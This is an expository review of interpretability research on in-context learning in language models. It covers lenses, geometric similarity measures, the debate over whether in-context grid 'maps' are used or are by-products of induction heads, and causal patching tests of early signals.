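A lens, with or without a correction, detects only changes that the output matrix can turn into the target token. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this with function vectors, the differences between a model's average activations with and without examples of a task. Adding such a vector can make a model do the task with no examples in the prompt. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this worked even though the right answer had almost never appeared in the logit lens's top ten at any layer before steering. For such tasks, the intermediate readings in Llama and Gemma hardly changed even when steering succeeded.

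A small neural-network probe could read the answer in five of those ten combinations, so some of the information was present in a form the lens couldn't decode. Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens that rescales each number in the vector separately, but it made little difference. A full tuned lens, which can combine the numbers, might do better. The middle layers may therefore have changed even where the lens readings stay flat.

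A longer context can also change how well the lens works. Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses on 2,048-token stretches of text like the models' training data, which is very different from a long list of questions with one-word answers. On conversations with Vicuna, a chat version of LLaMA 13B, their lens for the original model worked about as well as a specially trained one, but that comparison didn't include much longer contexts.

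*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions encoding a network's structure moved as the number of demonstrations increased from 0 to 32. Probes trained at one number of demonstrations did worse at others, although new probes trained at each number read the structure equally well. A lens with a fixed correction could fail in the same way.

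A shift in the target's reading may come from the lens rather than from the examples. To check, researchers can use neutral text that shouldn't affect the target and measure the KL divergence between each layer's reading and the final output at every context length. If the divergence also changes with length in neutral text, the lens may have caused the shift.

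## Do internal representations reorganise before answers improve?

Researchers compare a model's vectors with one another to look for changes that a lens can't detect. They might check whether words that often appear side by side in the context come to have similar vectors. In the best-known experiment, a model's vectors for 16 words formed a map of an unfamiliar grid, and this apparently happened shortly before its predictions improved. Other researchers have reproduced the map, but they disagree about whether the model uses it or produces it as a by-product of copying.

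### Comparing vectors across context lengths

The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A researcher can use it to measure how far the vector for "apple" has turned between the 100th word of a context and the 1,000th. The result is easy to misread because a model's vectors often have a large part in common, which can hide the differences between them. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), from each leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

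Representational similarity analysis compares whole sets of vectors. For 16 words, a researcher computes the 120 distances between pairs of word vectors at one context length, does the same at another, and correlates the two lists. The second list can also come from a hypothesis, such as the number of steps between the words on a grid. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the distances, so this method can show that a structure is still present even if its directions have changed, whereas a frozen probe might fail on the same vectors.

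Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also ignores rotation, and it ignores overall size too. Let X and Y hold the vectors for the same words at two context lengths, with one row per word, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets have the same shape. It can be badly misleading with few words and long vectors. Two unrelated sets of 16 random vectors, each 4,096 numbers long as in Llama-3.1-8B, have a CKA above 0.99. Random vectors of that length are nearly all at right angles, so in both sets every word is about equally far from every other. Real vectors vary along fewer directions, which reduces the problem, but a researcher still needs a baseline from shuffled word labels or a corrected version of the formula.

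### Dirichlet energy

If researchers know which words should be neighbours, they can use Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours' vectors:

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², over all neighbouring words i and j

Some papers count every pair twice, which doubles the energy at every context length. Suppose a context teaches that "apple" is next to "bird" and "bird" is next to "car", and that each word's vector is a single number. The table also gives two measures that *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) uses alongside the raw energy. Normalised energy divides E by the summed squared distances between all pairs of words. Distance correlation, a form of representational similarity analysis, correlates the distances between vectors with the distances on the graph.

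| Arrangement | apple | bird | car | Energy | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 4 | 1 | 25 | 0.96 | −0.94 |
| In the right order | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Same order, half the size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| All identical | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

All three measures improve when the words line up in the right order. Halving every number in the vectors then cuts the energy by another three quarters without changing their arrangement. The energy is lowest when all the vectors are identical and so no longer distinguish the words. A fall in raw energy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a structure. Researchers can correct for shrinkage by normalising the energy, or by standardising the vectors first (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation).

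Normalised energy also needs a baseline. If the vectors are unrelated, all pairs are about equally far apart, so the expected normalised energy is the share of pairs that are neighbours. That share is two thirds in this example but one fifth on a 4×4 grid, where 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours.

### Other reasons for the vectors to move

A word's vector can change with its position in the text, even if the earlier text says nothing useful about it. Attention heads at later positions have more text to draw on, so what they add to the vector may change. To separate this effect from learning, a researcher can use neutral text of the same length, or the same words in shuffled order. Shuffling a walk on a grid keeps each word's frequency but removes the information about which words are neighbours. The researcher can also recompute the energy with the words assigned to random squares. If that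 energy falls just as much, the vectors have moved closer together regardless of which words are neighbours.

Averaging causes a different problem. Researchers usually represent each word by its average vector over recent occurrences, because a single occurrence is noisy. If a word's vectors vary around their mean with variance v, and the researcher averages nᵢ occurrences of one word and nⱼ of another, the expected squared distance between the averages is

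true squared distance + v/nᵢ + v/nⱼ

The last two terms shrink as the number of occurrences grows. Early in a context, while the averaging window is still filling, the energy can fall just because the averages are becoming less noisy.

Averaging vectors over a window of tokens also blurs the timing of a change. If every vector changed abruptly at token 200, an average over the last 50 tokens would be halfway through the change at token 225 and would complete it only at about token 250. A researcher who compared this average with predictions at single positions would date the internal change too late, and could miss that it came before the change in predictions. Falling noise at the start of a context can cause the opposite error, making the internal change appear to come first when it did not.

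### A map of a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to random squares of a 4×4 grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring squares and gave the model the resulting list of words. After each word, the model had to predict the next one, and any neighbour of the current word counted as correct. They also arranged words in a ring, where they used random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B.

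They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours, so no threshold hid small improvements. To measure the internal representations, they averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 tokens. They combined several walks that began on different words so that every word appeared. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

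After enough context, plotting the vectors from layer 26 of 32 along the top two directions gave a recognisable picture of the grid. The picture was wider in the middle than at the edges, which the researchers attribute to the walk visiting the central squares more often. For one ring, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

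When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the top two directions still showed the usual order. The new order appeared in the third and fourth directions, and the energy fell only there, so a plot of only the top two would have missed the change. With enough context, the model still learned to predict according to the new order.

Park and colleagues also proved that if a set of vectors has the lowest possible energy without collapsing, a PCA plot of them will show the graph. The directions they found had cosine similarities with those the theorem predicts of about 0.95 for the grid and about 0.75 for a hexagonal network. The clear plots and the low energy are therefore closely related results, not independent evidence.

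### Did the map come first?

As the context grew, the energy fell to a minimum, and soon afterwards accuracy began to climb rapidly. Park and colleagues saw this order in every model and task they tested, including two Gemma models and a smaller Llama. They took this to suggest that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. Standardising the vectors gave similar but noisier curves, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain the result.

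The order suggests that the representations reorganise first, but it is hard to say how large the lead is or whether a fairer comparison would still show it. The researchers judged the lead from the curves and didn't estimate its length in tokens or its uncertainty. They also compared energy with a probability rather than with log-odds, which might have shown the output changing earlier. During the first 50 tokens, while the window is filling up, the energy could fall because of the averaging.

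A better test would compare the energy at each context length with the log-odds of the neighbouring words against the other words on the grid. It would use the same number of occurrences in every average and repeat the comparison for many walks to put an error bar on the lead.

The paper is also inconsistent about how abrupt the change is. Its abstract calls the reorganisation "sudden", but a figure caption describes the model as "continuously" developing its representation. An appendix calls the change in accuracy "abrupt, discontinuous", but the main text compares it to a second-order phase transition, in which the curve bends without jumping. The energy could fall steadily while accuracy bends sharply, without a jump in either.

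The evidence for a bend is that accuracy improved slowly at first and then faster. Fitting two straight lines located the change well, but this method also finds a break in many smooth curves. The researchers described the slopes on a logarithmic scale of context length, where accuracy that rose by the same amount with every token would also look slow at first and fast later.

The break came later on larger grids, following a power law in the grid's side length. Park and colleagues suggest an analogy with percolation, in which a network suddenly becomes connected as links are added one by one. They call the analogy loose because testing it would need graphs whose sizes differ at least a hundredfold.

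Copying would also predict a later break on larger grids. As a baseline, Park and colleagues consider a model that can continue correctly from any word it has already seen. If words appear at random, the chance that a given word has appeared among l tokens is

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

where n is the number of words. This chance reaches 50% after about 0.69n tokens, which is 11 tokens for 16 words and 69 for 100. A grid with sides of length m has m² words, so doubling the side quadruples the context needed. That is itself a power law.

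The accuracy curves didn't match this baseline, or a version that required seeing each word twice, and the researchers concluded that memorisation couldn't explain the results. But the baseline assumes that a model copies perfectly as soon as copying is possible. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same grid task, interprets its copying curves more cautiously, as showing when copying becomes possible. A model could lag behind such a curve and still be copying if it copied more confidently with each repetition.

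Different measures of the map can also disagree. On a 16-word ring, Kowalyshyn and colleagues saw only part of the ring in a PCA plot after 200 tokens and a clear ring after 1,400. They concluded that the geometry and the accuracy change together. Yet their normalised energy, which should fall as the ring forms, went from 0.785 to 0.828, with an uncertainty of 0.076. On their scale, unrelated vectors would score about 1.07 and a perfect circle 0.08. The ring was therefore visible in two directions, but most of the variation lay in other directions, and the energy gives no evidence that the ring became clearer.

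### The case for copying

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model can do the grid task without a map. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. At each position, a previous-token head copies information about the preceding word into the current word's vector. If "bird" once followed "apple", the vector at that "bird" contains a trace of "apple". When "apple" comes up again, an induction head attends to that "bird" and raises the probability of "bird" as the next word. In a random walk on the grid, any word that followed "apple" before is one of its neighbours, so copying it gives a valid answer.

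The circuit was already well known, and Arditi looked for its heads using the method Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had developed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). He gave Llama-3.1-8B a sequence of 32 random tokens twice in a row, then ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the previous token, or to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy.

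He then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero during the grid task:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

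Without the 32 induction heads, the model kept its map but lost more than half its accuracy, so the map alone isn't enough for good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads damaged both the map and the accuracy. That result can't show whether the map contributes to accuracy, but it does suggest that the map comes from those heads.

Arditi proposes that the map is a by-product of mixing each word with the word before it. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector therefore contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbours. To test whether this is enough to produce a map, he gave each of the 16 words a random vector and mixed them once:

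new vector = own vector + average of the neighbours' vectors

PCA of the random vectors showed no structure. After one round of mixing, it showed a clear grid.

On a large grid, an inner word has four neighbours. If the squared distance between two random vectors is 2, one round of mixing lowers it to 1.5 for neighbours and raises it to 2.5 for other pairs with no neighbour in common. On the 4×4 grid, one round lowers the raw energy by a third on average and the normalised energy from 0.20 to about 0.11. Even a properly normalised fall in energy can therefore come from a single round of mixing, without the model inferring anything about the grid as a whole.

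The model's vectors fit this account. When Arditi plotted single occurrences instead of averages, "math" tended to lie between its own centre and the centre for the preceding word, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

Arditi acknowledges that the account doesn't explain why the map appears late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the context. Short contexts give poor averages because a word may not yet have followed each of its neighbours, but once the averaging window is full, one round of mixing should produce the same map at token 100 as at token 1,000.

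He points to a theory that might fill this gap. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) describes two processes, one along the context and one through the layers, that together push the vectors towards patterns that vary little between neighbours. If each layer mixes vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, and does so more thoroughly as the context grows, the map could sharpen gradually. That would explain a slow internal change even if the model doesn't use the map for its predictions.

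The toy model simplifies in other ways too. A real head adds only a transformed part of the previous vector, and many heads and feedforward networks act on the result.

### Does the model use the map?

Park and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random contexts by changing the last word's vector so that its position along the top two directions matched another word's. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% with no change and 16% with a random change. Matching three directions raised the figure to 68%. They concluded that these directions have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

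Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reproduced the map and found the three directions that best captured it across repeated runs. Deleting them from the model's vectors lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Removing 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the map's directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how the copying heads work.

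That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment used ten prompts and a single arrangement of the words. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length, so deleting them barely changes the vector and is a weak control. A fairer control would delete three directions that don't show the map but along which the vectors vary just as much. Ransome also writes that removing induction heads destroyed the map in Arditi's experiment, but the map survived.

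Both interventions could have the same effects on a model that only copied, because a word's position on the map also identifies the word. Moving the vector for "apple" to the position of "math" may make the copying heads treat it as "math" and retrieve the neighbours of "math". Deleting the map's directions may make the words harder to tell apart.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked for evidence against pure copying by mixing stretches of a grid walk with stretches of a ring walk over the same 16 words. When the shares were equal, the grid and the ring appeared along separate directions at right angles. They argue that copying would have produced one blended structure. They also copied the last position's vector from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. Doing this at layer 26 or later favoured grid neighbours that had never followed the current word in the ring prompt. But a vector from so late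 a layer may already contain the prediction for the grid prompt, and copying could have produced that prediction, because a grid walk of 1,400 tokens will have covered nearly all the connections.

Tasks that copying can't solve are more informative. Lepori and colleagues designed one for three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The model read a sequence of words from a walk on a grid, then examples that paired a word with the word two squares below it, and had to complete a new pair. The walk never put such words side by side, so the model had to use the grid's layout. On the 4×4 grid, accuracy reached only about 40%. When the researchers stated every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so understanding the rule was not the main difficulty.

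The words' vectors also reflected the grid less faithfully in the example pairs that followed the walk than they had during the walk. Longer walks, of 1,500 tokens, did not improve accuracy.

A short interruption impaired even ordinary next-word prediction. The models reliably continued the walk when it was in their own unfinished reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message, where several formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The map was about equally good in both cases, if anything slightly better in the second. Lepori and colleagues conclude that such representations are largely inert, meaning that the structure is present but the model doesn't use it for the task.

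This result fits the copying account well. An induction head looks up what followed the current word earlier in the context, but after the formatting tokens the current word is no longer part of the walk. The result also means that a researcher who saw the map form could not safely predict that the answers would soon improve.

For some combinations of model and graph, the map formed early and then degraded. In OLMo-2-13B, the map of a 16-word line formed quickly and collapsed much later in the context. The context length at which the map was clearest ranged from 100 to 1,600 across the combinations, so measuring at only one or two lengths could miss it.

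### Geometry in other tasks

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, by Hosseini, Li and colleagues, provides some evidence that Gemma-2-27B does more than copy word by word. The researchers gave each square of a hidden 4×4 grid four words with related meanings. The walk moved between squares, and at each step the model saw only one randomly chosen word from the current square. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares from appearing in sequence. After a long context, the model still favoured these unseen continuations over words from non-neighbouring squares, though less strongly than continuations it had seen. Copying might explain part of this if the heads match words by meaning as well as by identity, since the four words for each square had related meanings.

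They mainly measured how straight a path the vectors follow from token to token. At each later layer, they computed the angle between consecutive steps, which is zero on a straight line, averaged it over a sequence, and subtracted that average from the first layer's average. A positive value means that the later layer has straightened the path. As a control, they shuffled the tokens of ordinary passages. This reduced the straightening in the middle layers, so the straightening depends on the order of the text and not only on its words.

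In a grid task with 36 words, researchers tested a model on short new walks after five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. The paths traced by the model's internal representations became straighter as it got better at telling neighbours from other words. Across the five lengths, straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the neighbours' logits and 0.87 with the gap between neighbours and other words. Any two quantities that rise steadily with context will be strongly correlated over five points, so these figures are weaker evidence of a link than they seem. Five lengths are also too few to show whether the paths straighten before the answers improve.

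In question-and-answer tasks, straightening did not reliably accompany success. When the prompt contained examples such as "Latvia" followed by "Riga", the path through the formatting tokens straightened steadily with each example, but the path through the answers did not change significantly, even though the analysis used only sequences the model answered correctly. With riddles, the path through the answer became less straight between the first example and the eighth. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. A geometric measure that tracks learning on a grid may therefore fail to detect learning in other tasks, or may track only the model's adaptation to the format.

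*Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to ordinary classification. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters read up to 500 sentences about moral choices, each followed by a score of 0 or 1, and predicted the score of each new sentence. The researchers set each score by checking which side of a chosen direction the model's own vector for the sentence lay on, rather than by the sentence's moral content. They could make the task easier or harder by choosing directions along which the vectors vary a lot or a little.

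With directions of high variation, accuracy rose as examples accumulated, and the two groups of sentences became easier to separate in the final layer. Each group also became more compact and occupied fewer dimensions. With directions of low variation, both accuracy and geometry changed much less. Across all models, directions and numbers of examples, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with how easily a flat boundary could separate the groups, and at −0.87 with the number of dimensions each group occupied. When the researchers tested one model, Qwen3 4B, on five datasets, the correlations were weaker, at 0.52 and −0.58.

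These correlations combine easy tasks with hard ones. An easy direction could have better accuracy and better-separated groups than a hard one at every context length, which would produce a strong correlation even if one measure always changed well before the other. To find out whether the geometry changes first, researchers would have to follow each model and direction separately. At each increase in the number of examples, they would compare the gain in separation with the gain in the log-odds of the correct score. They would also need to measure earlier layers, since the final layer's vectors are only one step from the output.

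## Does information that can be read early actually drive the later answer?

A change inside a model affects the answer only if later parts of the computation use it. Probes, lenses and geometric measures can show that information is present, but not whether anything uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the information and measure the answer again.

### Why a readable signal can go unused

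A linear probe can pick up any pattern in a vector that correlates with its labels. Later layers are more selective, because their weights respond to only some directions and attention heads collect information only from the positions they attend to. Lepori and colleagues found word grids in models' vectors, but the models mostly failed to use them. This may be a case of information that never reaches the answer.

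Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector as a combination of a few features from a list of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each one matched the probe's direction, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

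Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the features were chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but less than their importance to the probe would suggest.

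Attention heads show a similar split. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B by how consistently they encoded a concept, such as "antonym", across question formats. It also ranked them by how much copying each head's output into a prompt with scrambled examples raised the probability of the right answer. No head was in the top 20 of both rankings.

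Information that is hard to read can also affect the answer. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer vectors that influenced the count even though a probe could read the count from them only weakly. So if a probe detects nothing early in a context, something there may still affect the later answer.

### What each intervention tests

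Ablation tests whether the model needs a signal to produce its answer, and patching tests whether the signal is enough to change the answer in another prompt. Steering shows how much the answer shifts as researchers strengthen or weaken the signal. Researchers can use all three methods at every context length, but before the answer changes, they have to measure the effect in log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of "Yes" is −2 after 40 examples, and removing an early signal lowers it to −3. The model prints "No" both times, so anyone who scored only the answers would conclude that the signal had no effect.

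Gao and Gao (2026) give a good example of how to run such tests in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave models sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and measured every effect as a change in the log-odds of the right label. Most of their interventions use twin prompts, which match token for token except in one stretch, such as a single sentence, so they can move a vector from one prompt to the same place in the other. When they steer, they push by the amount that separates the twins, because a stronger push could have effects that the model's own signal never has. They also compare each result with the effect of using random heads or directions.

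Their results show why ablating a single component can mislead. Even if the ablation changes nothing, the model may still be getting the same signal from somewhere else. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 heads in the upper layers look up the labels of sentences similar to the new one. Removing any one of them lowered the log-odds by at most 0.09. Removing 20 of them together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

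### A task that can be read everywhere but transferred from few places

Li and colleagues compared readable and usable information in Gemma 3 models. Their 14 simple tasks included finding antonyms, translating English into French, picking the last of five words and counting the colours in a list of three words.

Once the context contained one full example, classifiers could identify the task almost perfectly at every formatting token. But in most tasks, only the vector at the colon just before the answer could transfer the task to a prompt with no examples.

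That vector came from a prompt that ended in an unrelated question, so it could not simply contain the right answer. For each task, the researchers chose the best layer using 50 questions and tested it on the rest.

Vectors from prompts with more examples restored more of the models' accuracy on every task except counting colours and counting fruit, 12 of the 14 tasks in all. The models got much better at both counting tasks with more examples, but even after 32 examples, the copied vector restored less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require intermediate steps that the model doesn't condense into one vector. The counting tasks were also hard to transfer in Qwen3 models, as were French translation and picking the first of five words.

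In the 12 successful tasks, the accuracy restored by the vector stayed a fairly stable fraction of the accuracy with the examples present. The usable signal therefore grew along with the model's performance and showed no clear lead over it. The task's identity was readable earlier, but being readable did not make a vector usable. (They scored exact matches, so a weak vector could have moved the log-odds without producing a right answer.)

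The final colon differs only partly from the other formatting tokens. Classifiers trained only on the other tokens could also identify the simple tasks perfectly at the final colon. The same readable signal was therefore present in both places, and a probe could not have shown which place held a version the model could use. In some tasks, moving a vector from the colon after "Q" to the final colon partly restored performance, so where a vector is inserted matters as well as its content.

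The usable signal also seems to form only where the answer requires it. Some prompts combined different tasks, such as giving the antonym of one word and then naming the company behind a product. The vector at the colon restored only the first task. In the Gemma models, copying vectors from the commas before the later answers restored 30% to 46% of those answers, while putting the colon's vector at those commas restored less than 1%. A signal can therefore get steadily stronger from example to example while being absent from most tokens in between.

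### Perfect probes and no transfer

Cheng and Zhang (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one of eight tasks, such as capitalizing a word, repeating it or giving its opposite. From layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy from the last token of the last example.

They averaged that token's vector over ten prompts for one task, then wrote the average into prompts that demonstrated another task. The model never switched to the first task at any of the 28 layers. Using the first token of the test question gave the same result. Replacing the last example token's vector with zeros or random numbers at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, so the model didn't need it there.

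Next they replaced the vectors at all the example answers, about 19 tokens, at layer 8. The model then performed the new task about 90% of the time, averaged over three pairs of tasks that transferred well. When they replaced the vectors at only ten of these tokens, the model switched tasks 10% of the time, and with seven or fewer it almost never switched. Replacing only the vectors at the example inputs had no effect.

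The 90% is unusually high. The average across all 56 pairs of tasks was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. One of those seven may not be a transfer. When vectors from the capital-letters task were put into prompts about doubling numbers, all ten outputs counted as successes. Capitalizing a number leaves it unchanged, so a model that only repeated its input would also have scored perfectly.

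Neither noise nor vectors from a random source ever produced the new task, so disruption alone can't explain the successful transfers. The best pair switched 95% of the time with the right vectors in the correct positions, and still switched 55% of the time when the positions were shuffled. Transfer failed between two versions of the capital-letters task when one added a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the vectors carry a template for the form of the output rather than an abstract task.

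They also report that the first token of the test question is necessary, because adding noise to it in the first half of the network ruined 53% to 100% of the answers. But that token is part of the word the model has to work on, so damaging it could ruin an answer even if the token carried no information about the task.

### A circuit that works before accuracy is high

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used examples made of three arbitrary words. The third word repeated the first under one rule (ABA) and the second under the other (ABB). The model then saw two new words and had to supply the third.

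Earlier work had traced this ability to three groups of attention heads. At the third word of each example, abstraction heads represent the words by their roles in the pattern. At the end of the prompt, induction heads use the pattern to predict which role comes next. Retrieval heads then fetch the word that fills that role.

In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. To measure each head's influence, Wessel moved its output between prompts with opposite rules and recorded the change in the log-odds of the two possible answers. For the strongest induction head, the change was 1.4 with one example, 2.7 with two, 5.8 with four and 9.0 with ten. Its influence grew almost in proportion to the number of examples up to four, then more slowly. The most influential heads in each group stayed mostly the same as examples were added. *Latent Concept Disentanglement*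 (2025) also links gains in accuracy from added examples to an existing circuit becoming more causally important.

These scores come only from prompts that the model answered correctly. With one example of the ABA rule, the model answered fewer than half of the prompts correctly, so the scores may overstate how well the circuit usually works in that case.

Wessel also copied the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. The table shows Gemma's accuracy on the ABA rule:

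| Outputs copied from a ten-example prompt | Into no examples | Into one example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 17% |
| Abstraction heads | not applicable | 20% |
| Induction heads | 31% | 71% |
| Induction heads, from a prompt with different words | 23% | 54% |
| Retrieval heads | 18% | 67% |
| All available groups | 56% | 88% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 0.5% | 9% |

The rise from 1% to 56% required outputs from only 16 of the model's 208 heads, at a single position. With the same two words in the prompt, the model tended to repeat the first word when those outputs came from an ABA prompt and the second when they came from an ABB prompt.

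Part of the effect could come from copying the answer itself, because the ten-example prompt ended with the same two words and its retrieval heads may already have fetched the right one. The row with different words is the best check, since that prompt could not have contained the answer. Accuracy in that row still rose from 1% to 23%, so the induction heads carry information about the rule. In Llama 3.1-8B, copying these heads from a prompt with different words worked about as well as copying them from a matched prompt.

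In another test, Wessel summed the average outputs of 29 heads and injected the result into prompts with no examples. Accuracy rose to 86%, but fell to 13% when Wessel also removed the retrieval heads. The injected vector was scaled to 25 times its original strength, and without this scaling accuracy reached only 2%. This experiment shows that the retrieval heads can use a strong signal about the rule, but provides little evidence about the effect of a signal at its normal strength.

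### Why the patching results differ

The three studies changed different things in different prompts:

| Study | Prompt that received the vectors | Where the change was made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no examples | final colon, one layer | most simple tasks transferred |
| Cheng and Zhang | five examples of another task | one earlier token, one layer | 0% transferred |
| Cheng and Zhang | five examples of another task | all example answers, one layer | about 90% for three good pairs |
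| Wessel | no examples | last token, 16 heads in several layers | accuracy rose from 1% to 56% |

The results differ partly because the studies tested different token positions. Cheng and Zhang's single-position tests left out the last token before the answer, where Li and colleagues found their strongest task vectors and Wessel inserted the heads' outputs. Li and colleagues also found almost no transfer at earlier tokens. Cheng and Zhang's 0% result is therefore not evidence against a usable signal at the last token.

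The number of positions matters because the receiving prompts had different amounts of opposing evidence. When Cheng and Zhang changed one token, the other example answers still demonstrated the old task, whereas the prompts with no examples contained nothing to oppose the new signal. A direct comparison would require patching the last token in Cheng and Zhang's five-example prompts, with the same tasks and scoring.

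Patching can also import evidence that the shorter context never contained. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, give an exact formula for an attention head's output:

u = w·u′ + b

Here u′ is the output the head would give without attending to the examples, w is the share of its attention that falls outside them, and b is the examples' contribution to its output. With no examples, w is 1 and b is zero. Copying a head's output from a ten-example prompt therefore adds a contribution that the shorter prompt could not have produced.

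Wessel's 56% shows that the later parts of the circuit can use information about the rule even when the prompt has no examples, but not that such information was present in that prompt. Moving single heads' outputs between prompts with one example each tests a weak early signal better, because both prompts contain the same amount of evidence. But this shows only an effect on the answer after one example, not on a later switch.

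### Testing whether an early signal moves the switch

If an early signal helps cause a later switch, changing the signal well before the switch should move the crossover point by a predictable amount. None of these three patching studies included that test.

In the running example, the log-odds is −6 + 0.1N, so the crossover comes at 60 examples. Suppose a probe's score has been rising since the start. At 40 examples, the researcher resets the vectors that carry this signal to their starting level along the probe's direction, without changing the text. If the log-odds falls from −2 to −3, the signal accounts for one of the four units gained. If later examples add as much evidence as before, the log-odds should stay 1 lower and the crossover should move from 60 to 70.

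For small changes,

change in N* ≈ −δ / s

where δ is the change in log-odds and s is the amount that each example adds near the crossover. Here that is 1 / 0.1, or ten examples. The prediction depends on the shape of the curve, so the researcher has to measure the curve first. With diminishing returns (α = 0.5) and the same starting point and crossover, lowering the log-odds by 1 would move the crossover to about 82.

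Bigelow and colleagues predicted crossover points accurately under steering, but they kept the steering on throughout and chose its strength. A stricter test would undo only the model's own change at 40 examples, then let the model read the remaining examples without interference. The effect may last, because later tokens can still attend to the altered vectors, or it may fade as new evidence arrives, as it did when Li, Wu and colleagues steered models only once in their coin-tossing experiment.

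If the log-odds falls at 40 examples but the crossover stays at 60, the signal mattered at first and later examples made up for its loss. If neither changes, the signal may be a by-product, or the model may have copies of it elsewhere. The researcher would then have to change every position that carries the signal and try other layers, since Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. Changing a random direction along which the vectors vary just as much should not move the crossover. If this change does move it, the cause may be general disruption.

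The size of the effect may also change with context length. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how strongly attention heads attend to matching examples in prompts with 12 examples. It worked fairly well when each class had only one example, but it failed with 18 examples, where the typical error was about twice the limit they had set. A researcher should therefore measure δ at several context lengths before the switch.

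## How can a real break be told from a steep curve sampled too thinly?

To predict how far an intervention will move a switch, researchers need to know the shape of the curve around it. An early change that would move the switch on a steady curve may not move it at all if the log-odds jump at one particular example. An apparent jump may be a real break, meaning a sudden change in level or slope, or a smooth, steep curve measured at too few context lengths.

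### Five readings of a smooth curve

In the running example, the log-odds of "Yes" is −6 + 0.1N. Suppose a researcher measures it at only five lengths:

| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability | Gain in log-odds | Gain per added example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.9 | 0.3% | | |
| 4 | −5.6 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 16 | −4.4 | 1.2% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 64 | +0.4 | 60% | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| 256 | +19.6 | about 100% | 19.2 | 0.1 |

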